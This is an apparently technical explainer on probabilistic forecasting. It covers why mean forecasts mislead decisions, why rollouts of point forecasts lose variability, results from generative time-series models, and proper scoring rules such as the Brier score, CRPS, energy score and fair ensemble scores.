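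When a shortfall and a surplus have different costs, the best single value shifts away from the mean. Suppose an electricity supplier must commit to an amount ten days ahead, demand follows the running example (measured from its normal level), and each unit of shortfall costs four times as much as each unit of surplus. Committing to slightly more saves 4 per unit if demand turns out higher and wastes 1 per unit if it turns out lower. The expected saving and waste balance at the 80th percentile, about 1.49, where demand is four times as likely to fall below the commitment as above it. The expected cost is 1.31 there and 1.87 at the mean of 0.70, which is 42% higher.

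This supplier needs only one number, and a network trained with the matching quantile loss would learn to predict it. But if a shortfall came to cost three times as much as a surplus, the best commitment would be the 75th percentile, about 1.33, and the supplier would have to retrain the network. The full distribution gives the best commitment for any cost ratio, so suppliers with different costs could all use it.

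Some decisions depend on how severe the bad outcomes are. Many financial institutions measure risk with the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the outcomes beyond a given quantile. In the running example, the worst fifth of outcomes begins at 1.49 and averages 2.01. Gneiting proved that no loss has this average as its only best forecast, so, as with the variance, nobody can train a model to output it alone.

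The mean can also mislead a shop setting a price. If every customer would pay at most £10 for a product, the shop does best to charge £10. If half would pay at most £5 and half at most £15, the mean is still £10, but charging £10 brings in only £5 per customer, while charging £15 brings in £7.50. The average willingness to pay is the same in both markets, so the shop can't choose the best price from the average alone. *Contextual Learning for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) makes the general point that regression learns only the expectations of the underlying distributions, which is not enough for stochastic optimisation, the study of the best decisions under uncertainty.

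### The mean of a function is not the function of the mean

Forecasts are often inputs to further calculations, and the conditional mean can mislead when the calculation is nonlinear. For example, the power carried by wind grows with the cube of its speed. If the forecast speed has a mean of 10 metres per second and a standard deviation of 3, cubing the mean gives 1,000. But a gust of 13 adds more to the cube than a lull of 7 takes away, and for a Gaussian forecast the average of the cube is 1,270. Using the mean speed therefore underestimates the average power by about a fifth, even though the speed forecast is unbiased.

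For any smooth function, the gap between its average value and its value at the mean is roughly half its second derivative at the mean times the variance. For the cube, this is half of 60 times 9, or 270. The gap is zero for a straight line, positive where the function curves upward, and negative where it curves downward. A real turbine's output levels off in strong winds, so near that range the power calculated from the mean speed is too high instead of too low.

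Certainty equivalence fails for the same reason when the uncertain quantity multiplies the action. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by one point, and each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by one point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the bank raises the rate by u, the expected squared miss is (1 − u)² + 0.25u². A bank that considered only the mean effect would choose u = 1, with an expected squared miss of 0.25. The best choice is u = 0.8, with an expected squared miss of 0.20. The best increase is smaller because the variance of the outcome grows with the size of the increase.

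William Brainard published this result in 1967, and it became a familiar argument for cautious monetary policy. Vansteenberghe shows that its scope is narrower. In one later study of a small economic model with uncertain coefficients, the best response shrank by only 2.5%. Another study found that the best response may be stronger when the uncertainty is about the persistence of inflation, because prompt action reduces uncertainty about the future. So an action based only on the mean can be too strong or too weak, and finding out which requires information beyond the mean.

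Certainty equivalence can also fail when the controller has limits. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) shows that, with constraints, it still holds when planning one step ahead, but over longer horizons it holds only in part of the state space. In the running example, suppose the push can't exceed 0.5 in either direction. The operator then wants to push harder than the limit allows whenever the value is more than 1.11 from zero. Near zero, a kick adds 0.405 times its variance to the expected cost of the following step. Well past 1.11, it adds 0.81 times its variance, because the operator can no longer push back in proportion. The best push beforehand therefore depends on the spread of the kicks.

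Lee adds cases in which an action changes what the controller will learn. For example, a robot might benefit from turning its camera towards an obstacle before moving, but no calculation that treats the current estimate as certain would show this benefit.

### A forecast of a state that hardly ever occurs

So far the mean has been a plausible outcome, if not the most useful one. It can also be an unlikely one. The standard example is the double well, a continuous-time process:

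dX = (X − X³) dt + 0.5 dW

Over a short time dt, X changes by (X − X³) dt plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.25 dt. The term X − X³ is zero at −1, 0 and 1. It is positive between 0 and 1 and negative above 1, so it pushes positive values towards 1 and, by symmetry, negative values towards −1. X therefore behaves like a randomly shaken ball in a landscape with two valleys, at −1 and 1, and a hill between them at 0. The valleys are stable, while any small disturbance at the top of the hill makes the ball roll down.

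If the ball starts on the hilltop, at 0, every sequence of kicks that takes it to the right has an equally likely mirror image that takes it just as far to the left. The conditional mean is therefore 0 at every lead time, and repeating the one-step mean forecast also gives 0. A forecaster trained on squared error would learn to return 0. *Learning Stochastic Dynamical System via Flow Map Operator* (2023), which uses the double well as one of its tests, trains a network on squared error to approximate the conditional mean of the next state, and needs a second network to learn the random part.

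The ball itself does not stay there. *Domain wall propagation and nucleation in a metastable two-level system* gives the long-run density of such a process at a point as proportional to exp(−2F/s), where F is the height of the landscape and s is the noise variance per unit time. Here F is X⁴/4 − X²/2, which is 0 on the hilltop and −1/4 at the bottom of each valley, and s is 0.25. The density at −1 or 1 is therefore exp(2), or about 7.4, times the density at 0.

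Ten time units after a start at 0, the distribution has almost reached this long-run form. About 61% of outcomes lie within 0.25 of the bottom of a valley, and only 5% lie within 0.25 of the forecast, 0. Yet 0 still minimizes expected squared error, at 0.85. A forecast of 1 has an expected squared error of 1.85, because about half the time the ball is in the other valley, about two units away.

Changing the loss to absolute error doesn't help, because the median is also 0. Taggart notes that if a distribution has two humps with nothing between them, any value in the gap can be a median. Adding the correct variance doesn't help much either. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.85 puts 21% of outcomes within 0.25 of the hilltop, four times the true share, and makes 0 the most likely value.

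The mean is a better guide from other starting points. *A Training-Free Conditional Diffusion Model for Learning Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) follows the same system from 1.5, to the right of the right-hand valley, and plots its distribution after 0.5, 10, 30 and 100 time units. Soon after the start, nearly every run is in the right-hand valley, and so is the mean. Crossings between the valleys are rare. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the standard formula for the average time a particle takes to pass from one valley to another. *Weak-Form Recovery of Stochastic Generators* (2026) uses this formula to get about 32.8 time units for a double well with this noise level. Over lead times of that order, the runs gradually divide between the valleys and the mean moves towards the hilltop, where there are few runs.

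### A test for any decision

We can plot the difference in cost between two of the decision-maker's options against the outcome.

If the graph is a straight line, the average difference is the line's height at the mean outcome, so the mean is enough. This is true of the haulier's two routes and of squared error, where the loss from forecasting 1 minus the loss from forecasting 0 is (1 − Y)² − Y² = 1 − 2Y. If the graph bends or jumps, two distributions with the same mean can require different choices, and the graph's shape shows what else the forecast has to include.

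| Difference in cost between two options | Forecast needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Mean | Diesel price, squared error |
| Parabola | Mean and variance | Interest rate with an uncertain effect |
| Bends at the amounts chosen | The quantile that matches the cost ratio | Electricity supply |
| Jumps at a fixed limit | Probability of crossing the limit | Medicine shipment |
| Any other shape, or many users with different costs | Whole distribution | Public weather forecast |

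Only the range where the outcome could plausibly fall matters. If the limit for the medicine were 6 instead of 1.5, the jump would lie more than five standard deviations above the mean, and the shipper could ignore it. The mean is also enough if the rest of the distribution is already known, as in the running example.

A decision about several quantities at once may depend on how they vary together. Suppose two towns each have a forecast minimum of 3 degrees with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 2, and the council must hire a second gritting lorry only if both towns freeze. Each town has a 6.7% chance of freezing. The chance that both freeze is 6.7% if the two errors are always equal, 0.4% if they are independent, and zero if they are always opposite. Even a perfect distribution for each town separately doesn't determine this chance, so the council needs samples of the two temperatures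 together.

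## Why does a simulation built by repeating a point forecast lose its variability?

A point forecaster usually covers one short step, such as the next six hours of weather. To look further ahead, forecasters run a rollout, in which each forecast becomes the input for the next. A rollout of a few steps can serve as a forecast for a particular day, while one of thousands of steps can serve as a simulation, from which an engineer might count how often a river floods or how long cold spells last. The conditional mean can be enough for a decision about one day, but a simulation made by feeding it back in at every step usually varies far too little.

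### The variance that each step should add

By the law of total variance, the long-run variance is the sum of the variance of the conditional mean and the average conditional variance. The first part carries over from the current value, and the second is added anew at each step. In the running example, they are 0.81 and 0.19.

A rollout of the conditional mean contains only the inherited part of each step, without the kicks. Suppose many runs start from random states in the long-run distribution, which has a variance of 1. The kicks keep the variance at 1 in the true process, but each step of the rollout multiplies it by 0.81 and adds nothing. After m steps, the variance across the rollouts is 0.81ᵐ, which is 12% of the true value after 10 steps and 1% after 22.

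The true process loses the influence of its starting state at exactly the same rate, but new kicks make up the difference.

Extremes disappear even faster than the variance. If each step is a day, the running example is above 2 on about 2.3% of days, or eight days a year. A mean rollout can be above 2 only if it started there, and it drops below 2 within a few days. A ten-year rollout would therefore contain almost no such days.

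Yet in this example the rollout is the best point forecast at every lead time. Ten steps ahead it gives 0.9¹⁰ x, which is the conditional mean. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, prove that for every stable linear process with Gaussian noise whose next value depends on a fixed number of past values, repeating the best one-step forecast gives the best forecast at each later step. These forecasts shrink exponentially towards the long-run mean, and their squared error rises towards the long-run variance. In the running example, the error reaches half that variance in 3.3 steps.

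Zhou and colleagues tested the theory on simulated series of 50,000 values, including one in which each value depends on the previous five. They fitted a simplified Transformer and an ordinary least-squares regression to that series. Both models followed the series when given the true history at every step, but when given their own output instead, both collapsed to the mean within 50 steps, the Transformer sooner. Least squares collapsed even though it estimates the right kind of rule for this series, so the collapse is not peculiar to Transformers.

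### Autocorrelation and the power spectrum

The autocorrelation of a series at lag k is the correlation between values k steps apart. In the running example it is 0.9ᵏ, or about 0.35 at ten steps. In a set of mean rollouts, the value after ten steps is always about 0.35 times the starting value, so the correlation between the two across rollouts is 1. The rollouts decay at the right average rate but have none of the scatter around it. A single long rollout soon has almost no variation left to correlate. From a start of 2, the value after 50 steps is 0.01, and it keeps shrinking.

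The power spectrum divides the variance of a series among frequencies, from slow swings to rapid jitter. At a frequency of ω radians per step, the running example has a power of:

0.19 / (1.81 − 1.8 cos ω)

This power is 19 for the slowest swings and about 0.05 for jitter that reverses direction at every step. Its average over all frequencies is 1, the long-run variance. The numerator is the variance of the kicks, and the denominator reflects how the rule amplifies slow changes and damps fast ones. Without kicks, the numerator is 0, so the power is 0 at every frequency.

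A finite rollout keeps a little power from its starting value. Over 1,024 steps, its spectrum has almost the same shape as that of the true process, but its power is about 195 times too low at every frequency. A plot that rescaled both spectra to the same height would hide this difference.

In a mean rollout of a weather map, different patterns lose their variance at different speeds. Suppose small showers and a broad pressure system each follow the running example, with correlations of 0.5 and 0.99 from one step to the next. After three steps, the rollout has less than 2% of the variance of the showers, but after 22 steps it still has 64% of the variance of the pressure system. The map therefore loses its small-scale detail long before it loses its broad patterns.

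### Nonlinear systems

In a linear system, repeating the one-step mean at least gives the correct mean at longer lead times, but this is not true in general. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) splits the error of a multi-step forecast into unavoidable noise, a gap due to the form of the model, and uncertainty from limited data. The gap due to the form of the model is zero on any dataset for linear predictors, but it is not guaranteed to be zero for nonlinear ones.

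Suppose the next value is half the square of the current one, plus a random kick with mean 0 and variance v. The one-step conditional mean is f(x) = x²/2. Repeating it gives the two-step forecast:

f(f(x)) = (x²/2)² / 2 = x⁴/8

The true process adds a kick e₁ before the second squaring, so the value after two steps is (x²/2 + e₁)²/2 + e₂. Expanding the square gives:

x⁴/8 + (x²/2) e₁ + e₁²/2 + e₂

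The terms linear in e₁ and e₂ average to zero, but e₁² averages to v, so the true two-step mean is x⁴/8 + v/2. If x starts at 1 and v = 0.19, the repeated forecast is 0.125 and the true mean is 0.22.

The one-step forecast here is perfect, so better training on single steps cannot remove the gap of v/2. Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, show that for a smooth function f and noise of variance σ², the true two-step mean is approximately f(f(x)) plus half of σ² times the second derivative of f. The wind-power calculation needed the same correction, but here it applies to the forecaster's own input. Repeating the one-step forecast omits this term even with unlimited data, whereas a separate model that learns the two-step forecast directly can avoid the error.

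Ben Taieb and Atiya also give reasons to accept the bias. Repeating one step requires estimating only one function, and when the record is short, the direct models have fewer examples and so vary more from one training set to another. A third approach is to train one model on the errors of its whole multi-step rollout. This can correct the mean at longer lead times, but the mean is still the forecast that minimizes squared error.

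In the double well, the rollout fails in a different way: it gets the mean wrong, even if the forecaster knows the exact conditional mean over a short time step. When that forecast is repeated from a start of 0.3, just to the right of the hilltop, the rollout moves into the right-hand valley, gets close to 1 after about three time units, and stays there permanently. In the true process, about 23% of runs from 0.3 reach the bottom of the left-hand valley before the right-hand one. The true mean therefore never rises above about 0.5, and it later falls back towards 0 as more runs cross between valleys.

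The variance across rollouts would not reveal this problem. If the starts come from the long-run distribution, half of the rollouts end near 1 and half near −1, so their variance is close to 1, which is higher than the true value of about 0.85. But each rollout has stopped moving, whereas a true run crosses between the valleys on average about every 33 time units. Checking a simulation therefore requires measuring variation over time within each run as well as the spread across runs.

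The double well also shows that the steady shrinkage in the running example is specific to that example's rule. A single step of the mean always loses the average conditional variance, but how the remaining variance changes in later steps depends on the shape of the conditional mean. If the conditional mean stretches small differences, as it can in a chaotic system, a mean rollout may keep fluctuating indefinitely. Its fluctuations still lack the variation that the noise should add, and they may not have the right size.

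### Why squared error at long lead times does not reveal the fault

Squared error at long lead times does not reveal that a rollout has collapsed, because a collapsed forecast has about the same error as the best possible one. Once a rollout has settled at the long-run mean, its mean squared error is the average squared distance of outcomes from that mean, which is the long-run variance.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for stable linear models in general. Latent world models predict a compressed description of their surroundings, so that a planner can try out actions in simulation before taking them. In the proof, a model is stable if its rollout settles at the long-run mean, and the limit of the error does not depend on the model's coefficients. In the running example, a model that multiplies by 0.5 at each step,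 one that multiplies by the correct 0.9, and one that always predicts 0 all end with the same error.

The table gives the expected squared error of five forecasters in the running example, averaged over starting states from the long-run distribution. The last forecaster uses the correct rule and adds a fresh random kick at every step, so it simulates the process perfectly.

| Forecaster | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | Limit |
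|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.9 (correct mean) | 0.19 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Multiply by 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.19 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Always predict 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Multiply by 0.9 and add a kick | 0.38 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2 |

The perfect simulation has the largest error at ten steps and beyond because the noise in the forecast adds to the noise in the outcome, as it did for the forecaster that looked up similar past prices. Anyone who chose between these models by squared error at long lead times would reject the only one with the right variability. Averaging many runs of the simulation would reduce its error to that of the correct mean, but the average would be as flat as the mean.

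The errors at shorter lead times do separate the models. Multiplying by 0.99 is almost as accurate as the correct rule at one step but much worse at ten, because the rollout stays far from zero long after the starting value has stopped having much effect on the real process. If a model settles at the wrong long-run mean, its mean squared error at long lead times exceeds the long-run variance by the square of the offset. A test at those lead times can therefore detect a wrong mean, but it cannot detect that the rollout has stopped varying.

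Accurate one-step forecasts don't prevent this loss of variability either. Suppose a smoother process has a next value equal to 1.8 times the last, minus 0.81 times the one before, plus a kick. The best one-step forecast has a squared error of only 0.4% of the long-run variance, compared with 19% in the running example. A formula from You et al. gives the ratio of the final error to the best one-step error, which is about 264 for this process and 5.3 for the running example. A chart of the one-step forecasts would look nearly perfect, but a rollout of the same model would still shrink to zero.

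### A test with four kinds of network

Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, tested this loss of variability on the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the continuous form of the running example. In chemistry, simulating the motion of molecules takes a lot of computation, so they asked whether a network trained on a short simulation could generate more series with the same statistics.

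They trained four networks on a single trajectory of 100,000 points, cut into 9,898 overlapping windows of 1,024 points. Two networks, one convolutional and one a Transformer, learned to predict the next point from the previous 1,024 by minimising squared error. They generated new series by rollout from a real window. The other two, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model, generated all 1,024 points at once from random numbers. The variational autoencoder compresses each window into a short code and learns to rebuild the window from it. The diffusion model learns to remove noise from a window in stages.

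Huang and colleagues varied the correlation time, the number of steps over which the autocorrelation falls to about 37%, from 1 to 1,000. In the running example it is 9.5 steps. At a correlation time of 1 step, 86% of the variance is new at every step, so the past is of little use for predicting the next point. At 1,000 steps only 0.2% is new, so the next point is almost the same as the last. If the simulation loses variability because each outcome is replaced by its mean, the loss should be severe at short correlation times and mild at long ones.

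The researchers compared the average spectrum of 1,000 series generated by each network with that of 100 real trajectories. The error is the mean squared difference between the base-10 logarithms of the two spectra. An error of 1 therefore means the spectra typically differ by a factor of 10, and the table gives the equivalent factor for each error in brackets.

| Network | Correlation time 1 step | 10 steps | 1,000 steps |
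|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, next point | 6.06 (290) | 2.25 (32) | 0.0087 (1.2) |
| Convolutional, next point | 1.07 (11) | 1.45 (16) | 0.063 (1.8) |
| Variational autoencoder, whole window | 0.39 (4.2) | 0.29 (3.5) | 0.53 (5.3) |
| Diffusion, whole window | 0.00046 (1.05) | 0.0069 (1.2) | 0.0033 (1.1) |

The Transformer's spectrum was wrong by a typical factor of 290 at the shortest correlation time and 1.2 at the longest. The convolutional network was also much more accurate at the longest correlation time, though it did not improve steadily as the correlation time increased. The diffusion model stayed within a factor of about 1.2 throughout. Each number is the median of five sets of series generated by one trained network, so the numbers don't measure how much the results would vary with a different training trajectory.

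At long correlation times, a simulation could have a good spectrum and still have the wrong distribution of values. Huang and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of generated and real values, which is 0 if the two match and 0.5 if every generated value equals the mean. At a correlation time of 1,000 steps, the gap was 0.27 for the Transformer, 0.13 for the convolutional network and 0.03 for the diffusion model. A rollout that predicted the conditional mean perfectly would also have too narrow a distribution here, because its variance falls to 13% of the true value by the end of the window.

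At the short end, the gaps for the two next-point networks were 0.37 and 0.24. The rollout of a perfect conditional mean would have collapsed almost at once and given a gap of about 0.5. The trained networks' rollouts moved more than that, probably because of errors in what the networks had learned. This extra movement is not the missing noise, and the spectrum errors show that its size and frequency were wrong.

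The variational autoencoder had the smallest gap of the four networks at every correlation time, but its spectrum was poor at all of them. The gap was small partly because the researchers rescaled every generated window to unit variance, since the raw output varied too little. Training minimises the squared error between a window and its reconstruction from a code of only 32 numbers. This favours averaging over any detail the code cannot hold, just as a point forecast averages over possible outcomes.

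The researchers repeated the comparison on a molecular simulation, using the energy gap between two iron-containing groups on a chain molecule in liquid acetonitrile. The gap fluctuates on several timescales and is not Gaussian. The diffusion model again had the lowest spectrum error, at 0.001, against 0.029 for the Transformer, 0.18 for the convolutional network and 0.31 for the autoencoder. The two next-point networks reproduced the shape of the autocorrelation, but their values covered too narrow a range.

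The next-point networks in the experiment use squared error and proceed step by step, while the diffusion model learns a distribution and generates the whole window together. Huang and colleagues did not test step-by-step models that output a distribution, so the results cannot show whether whole-window generation has an advantage of its own. For the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a step-by-step model that outputs a distribution can be exact, because it needs only the coefficient and the variance of the kick. The researchers therefore limit their conclusion to point prediction under squared error. Their diffusion model also generated series from scratch instead of continuing a given one, so its results do not measure forecasting skill.

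### Putting the noise back

In the running example, the remedy is to add a random kick with variance 0.19 at every step. The variance then converges to 1 from any starting value. In a general Markov system, the remedy is to draw each new state from the transition distribution instead of taking its mean. If the transition distribution is exact, the simulation has the same long-run distribution as the system.

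Huang and colleagues report that in molecular simulation, networks that predict a single next arrangement of the atoms typically need a thermostat, an artificial source of randomness. Even with one, their steps are only ten to a hundred times longer than those of an ordinary simulation. Networks that learn the distribution of the next arrangement can take steps thousands of times longer or more, over which much more of the outcome is random.

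A model that learns a distribution can still get the long-run variability wrong, because small errors in each step can build up. Suppose a model of the running example adds the correct kicks but multiplies by 0.95 instead of 0.9. Its one-step squared error, measured from the mean it predicts, rises by only 1.3%, from 0.19 to 0.1925. Its long-run variance is 0.19 / (1 − 0.95²), or 1.95, almost twice the true value. If the model multiplied by 1 or more, the variance would grow without limit and there would be no long-run distribution.

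*Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) therefore treats stability as a separate requirement for climate models. A model is stable if it has exactly one long-run distribution and approaches it from every starting state. The paper then compares the model's long-run distribution with that of the data, because a stable model can still settle into the wrong one.

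The way a generative forecaster draws its samples can also remove variance. *StocBench* (2026) tests several such models on a simulated two-dimensional fluid with random forcing. It starts rollouts from states in the fluid's long-run distribution, runs them for 50 steps, and checks whether the strength of the swirls at each scale stays the same. Some models turn random numbers into a sample by a fixed calculation, and others add more noise while generating the sample. The results suggest that the fixed calculation weakens the small swirls, while the added noise keeps them closer to their proper strength.

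A similar contraction can happen with real data. Vicens-Miquel, McGovern and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Rollouts as a Stabilization Mechanism for Long-Horizon Environmental Forecasting*, forecast storm surge, the part of the water level that tides do not explain, at three tide gauges in Texas. Each step covered 12 hours and used only recent surge values, with no information about the coming weather. At longer lead times, diffusion rollouts had smaller errors than rollouts of a network trained on squared error, but the diffusion rollouts also drifted towards typical water levels and lost variability.

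Vicens-Miquel and colleagues link the loss of detail to the missing weather information, but missing information alone should not make the samples too narrow. A forecaster without information about the coming weather should draw surges from the full range that the gauge records, including the storms. The narrow samples therefore suggest that the learned distribution was too narrow or that errors built up during the rollout. The smaller average error does not show whether the forecast kept its skill or merely moved closer to the mean.

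## How can a forecast distribution be scored when only one outcome occurs?

A tide gauge records one water level for each date, while a distributional forecast gives probabilities for a whole range of levels. The running example has the same mismatch. From a start of 2, the correct forecast for the next step is a Gaussian with mean 1.8 and variance 0.19. A next value of 2.3 would not make this forecast wrong, because values at least that high follow a start of 2 about one time in eight. It is also impractical to collect more outcomes from the same start, because the process almost never returns to exactly 2.

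Forecasters use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast distribution and a single outcome into one number, where lower is better. They average this number over many forecasts from many starting states. Each state supplies only one outcome, but that outcome is a random draw from the state's conditional distribution. If the expected score in every state is lowest for the true distribution, the long-run average is lowest for a forecaster who issues the true distribution every time. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, show that only scores meeting this condition guarantee that result for every system. Minimizing average squared error recovers the conditional mean from single outcomes in the same way.

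### Proper and improper scores

Scoring a forecast by the distance between the stated probability and the outcome can favor a false forecast. Suppose the true chance of rain tomorrow is 30%, with rain coded as 1 and a dry day as 0. A forecaster who says 30% is off by 0.7 if it rains and by 0.3 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A forecaster who says 0% is off by 1 if it rains and by 0 if it doesn't, which gives a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 0.30.

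Squaring the distance removes the fault. The expected score is then 0.21 for the honest forecast and still 0.30 for the forecast of no rain. In general, if the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected squared distance is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The squared error of a point forecast splits in the same way. The score is named after Brier, who in 1950 was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

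A score is proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. A score that gives every forecast the same value is proper but not strictly proper. The same is true of the squared error of the forecast distribution's mean, because every distribution with the correct mean achieves the lowest expected score, whatever its variance or shape.

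*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that strictly proper scores are preferable even when there is no human forecaster to keep honest, as when a program selects a model's parameters. In the rain example, a program that minimised the plain distance would choose 0%.

### Three strictly proper scores

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gives to the outcome:

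−log p(y)

Choosing a model's parameters to minimise the logarithmic score is the same as maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit a distribution. The score depends only on the density at the value that occurred, so it makes no difference whether the rest of the probability lay close to the outcome or far away. A forecast that gives zero density to a value that then occurs has an infinite score, and so does any point forecast of a continuous quantity. The score can't be applied directly to an ensemble of fifty values, because they have no density until a curve is fitted to them.

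The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids both problems. It starts from a yes-or-no question, whether the outcome will be at or below some threshold t. The forecast gives a probability F(t) for this, and the outcome makes the answer 1 or 0, which gives a Brier score for that threshold. The CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[y ≤ t])² dt

Here 1[y ≤ t] is 1 if the outcome y is at or below t, and 0 otherwise. An equivalent formula needs only samples. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, then:

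CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 1.4 and 2.2, and the outcome is 2.0. The two values are 0.6 and 0.2 from the outcome, an average of 0.4. Two independent draws from the forecast differ by 0.8 half of the time and are otherwise equal, so their average distance is also 0.4, and half of that is 0.2. The CRPS is therefore 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Without the second term, the best forecast would put all its probability on the median, as under absolute error. Subtracting this term rewards spread just enough to make the true distribution the best forecast.

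The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, such as degrees. For a point forecast, the second term is zero and the score equals the absolute error, so point forecasts and distributions can be compared on one scale.

In the running example one step ahead, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.436 around the conditional mean. If the forecast is the true distribution, a draw from it and the outcome are independent values from the same Gaussian. Their difference has twice the variance of either value, so its average size is 1.128 standard deviations. Two draws from the forecast also differ by 1.128 on average, and the CRPS subtracts half of that, so the expected CRPS is 1.128 − 0.564 = 0.564 standard deviations, or 0.246. The perfect point forecast, 0.9x, has an expected CRPS of 0.798 standard deviations, or 0.348. The full distribution's expected score is 29% lower, although both forecasts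 have the same mean.

The energy score extends the CRPS to several numbers at once, such as the temperatures at every point on a map. It replaces the distance between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers:

ES = average of ‖X − y‖ − ½ × average of ‖X − X′‖

The energy score is strictly proper for the joint distribution, including how the quantities vary together, provided the average distances are finite. The same holds if both distances are raised to a power β between 0 and 2. At β = 2 the score is no longer strictly proper, because it reduces to the squared error of the forecast mean. The average of ‖X − y‖² is the forecast's variance plus the squared distance from its mean to the outcome, and half the average of ‖X − X′‖² is also the variance, so the variances cancel.

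### Why squared error penalises honest samples

The RMSE of a single sample from a generative forecaster is a misleading score because the noise in the sample adds to the noise in the outcome, as it did in the rollouts that added a random kick at every step. If the conditional variance is v, a sample from the true conditional distribution has an expected squared error of 2v, compared with v for the conditional mean, so its RMSE is about 41% higher.

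Averaging M samples reduces their share of the variance to v/M, so the mean of the ensemble has an expected squared error of:

(1 + 1/M) v

If samples are drawn from the true conditional distribution, with variance v, the expected squared error of their average is 2v for one sample, 1.125v for eight, and 1.02v for 51. This explains Leith's finding that the average of an ensemble beats a single run. The argument doesn't depend on time, so it also applies to a program that restores missing detail in a blurred photograph. If the program's output is a random draw from the sharp photographs that could have produced the blurred one, its expected squared error is twice that of their blurry average.

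In *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, Brolly (2026) splits the expected squared error of any model that makes random forecasts into the squared error of the model's mean, the model's own variance, and a term the model cannot affect. Any spread in the forecasts therefore raises the expected squared error, even if it matches the true spread of outcomes.

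The table gives the scores of five one-step-ahead forecasts of the running example, averaged over starting states. The CRPS is in units of the standard deviation of the kicks, 0.436.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score | Squared error of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.564 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Right mean, half the true standard deviation | 0.610 | 1.40 | 0.24 |
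| Right mean, twice the true standard deviation | 0.656 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Point forecast of the mean | 0.798 | Infinite | 0.19 |
| Long-run distribution in every state | 1.29 | 1.42 | 2.00 |

The true distribution ranks first by CRPS and by logarithmic score, but third by the squared error of one sample, behind the point forecast and the forecast that is too narrow. Tuning a model to lower this error would remove all of its spread.

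*Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) compares ACE2.5-ERA5, a weather and climate model that produces ensembles, with its predecessor, which was trained on squared error and makes point forecasts. The usual test variable is the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up. Five days ahead, a single ensemble member had an RMSE of 63 metres, against 40 for the predecessor. If the ensemble is calibrated, a single member's RMSE should be √(2 / (1 + 1/9)) = 1.34 times that of the mean of nine members. The measured ratio was within 1% of this. The nine-member mean had an RMSE only 17% higher than the predecessor's. About 5 percentage points of that gap come from using nine members instead of very many. McGibbon and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the smaller number of training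 updates that a daily time step allows. A version with six-hour steps and more updates reached 37.5 metres, better than the predecessor.

The RMSE of a point forecast should therefore be compared with that of the mean of many samples. This comparison tests only the mean, so the samples also need a strictly proper score. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* lists RMSE among the improper scores that remain in wide use and lead to badly tuned forecast systems. That is accurate for the RMSE of single samples, but the squared error of the forecast distribution's exact mean is proper, although it can't detect a wrong spread.

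### Correcting for small ensembles

Proper scores apply to distributions, but a forecaster often has only a handful of samples. The simplest approach is to score the ensemble as a distribution that puts probability 1/M on each member. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, shows the problem with this approach using a one-member ensemble and an event with probability 1/4. If the member is drawn at random from the true distribution, it shows the event a quarter of the time, and its expected Brier score is 3/8. A member that never shows the event gets a better expected score of 1/4, since lower Brier scores are better.

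The same thing happens with the CRPS. Treating M members as the whole distribution gives:

(1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The double sum has M² terms, but M of them compare a member with itself and are zero. This makes the estimated average distance between draws too small by a factor of (M − 1)/M, so the score subtracts too little for the forecast's spread. In the running example, an ensemble drawn from the true distribution has an expected score of 0.564 × (1 + 1/M) standard deviations. With two members, the expected score is 0.846, worse than the perfect point forecast's 0.798.

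An ensemble can improve this uncorrected score by being too narrow. For Gaussian outcomes, Ferro finds that the expected score is lowest when members are drawn from a distribution whose standard deviation is 0.38 times the true one for two members, 0.63 times for four and 0.79 times for eight. Extending his calculation to 51 members, the size of ECMWF's ensemble, gives 0.96.

The correction is to divide by the number of pairs of different members:

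(1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The expected value of this fair CRPS is the CRPS of the distribution that the members came from, for any ensemble of at least two members. The same change corrects the energy score. A score is fair if, among ensembles sampled at random from a distribution, those sampled from the true distribution have the best expected score. Ferro credits this idea to Fricker and colleagues (2013). He also proves that no useful fair score exists for a single member, because some value or set of values always has the best expected score, and a forecaster who always issued one of these would do at least as well on average as one who sampled from the true distribution.

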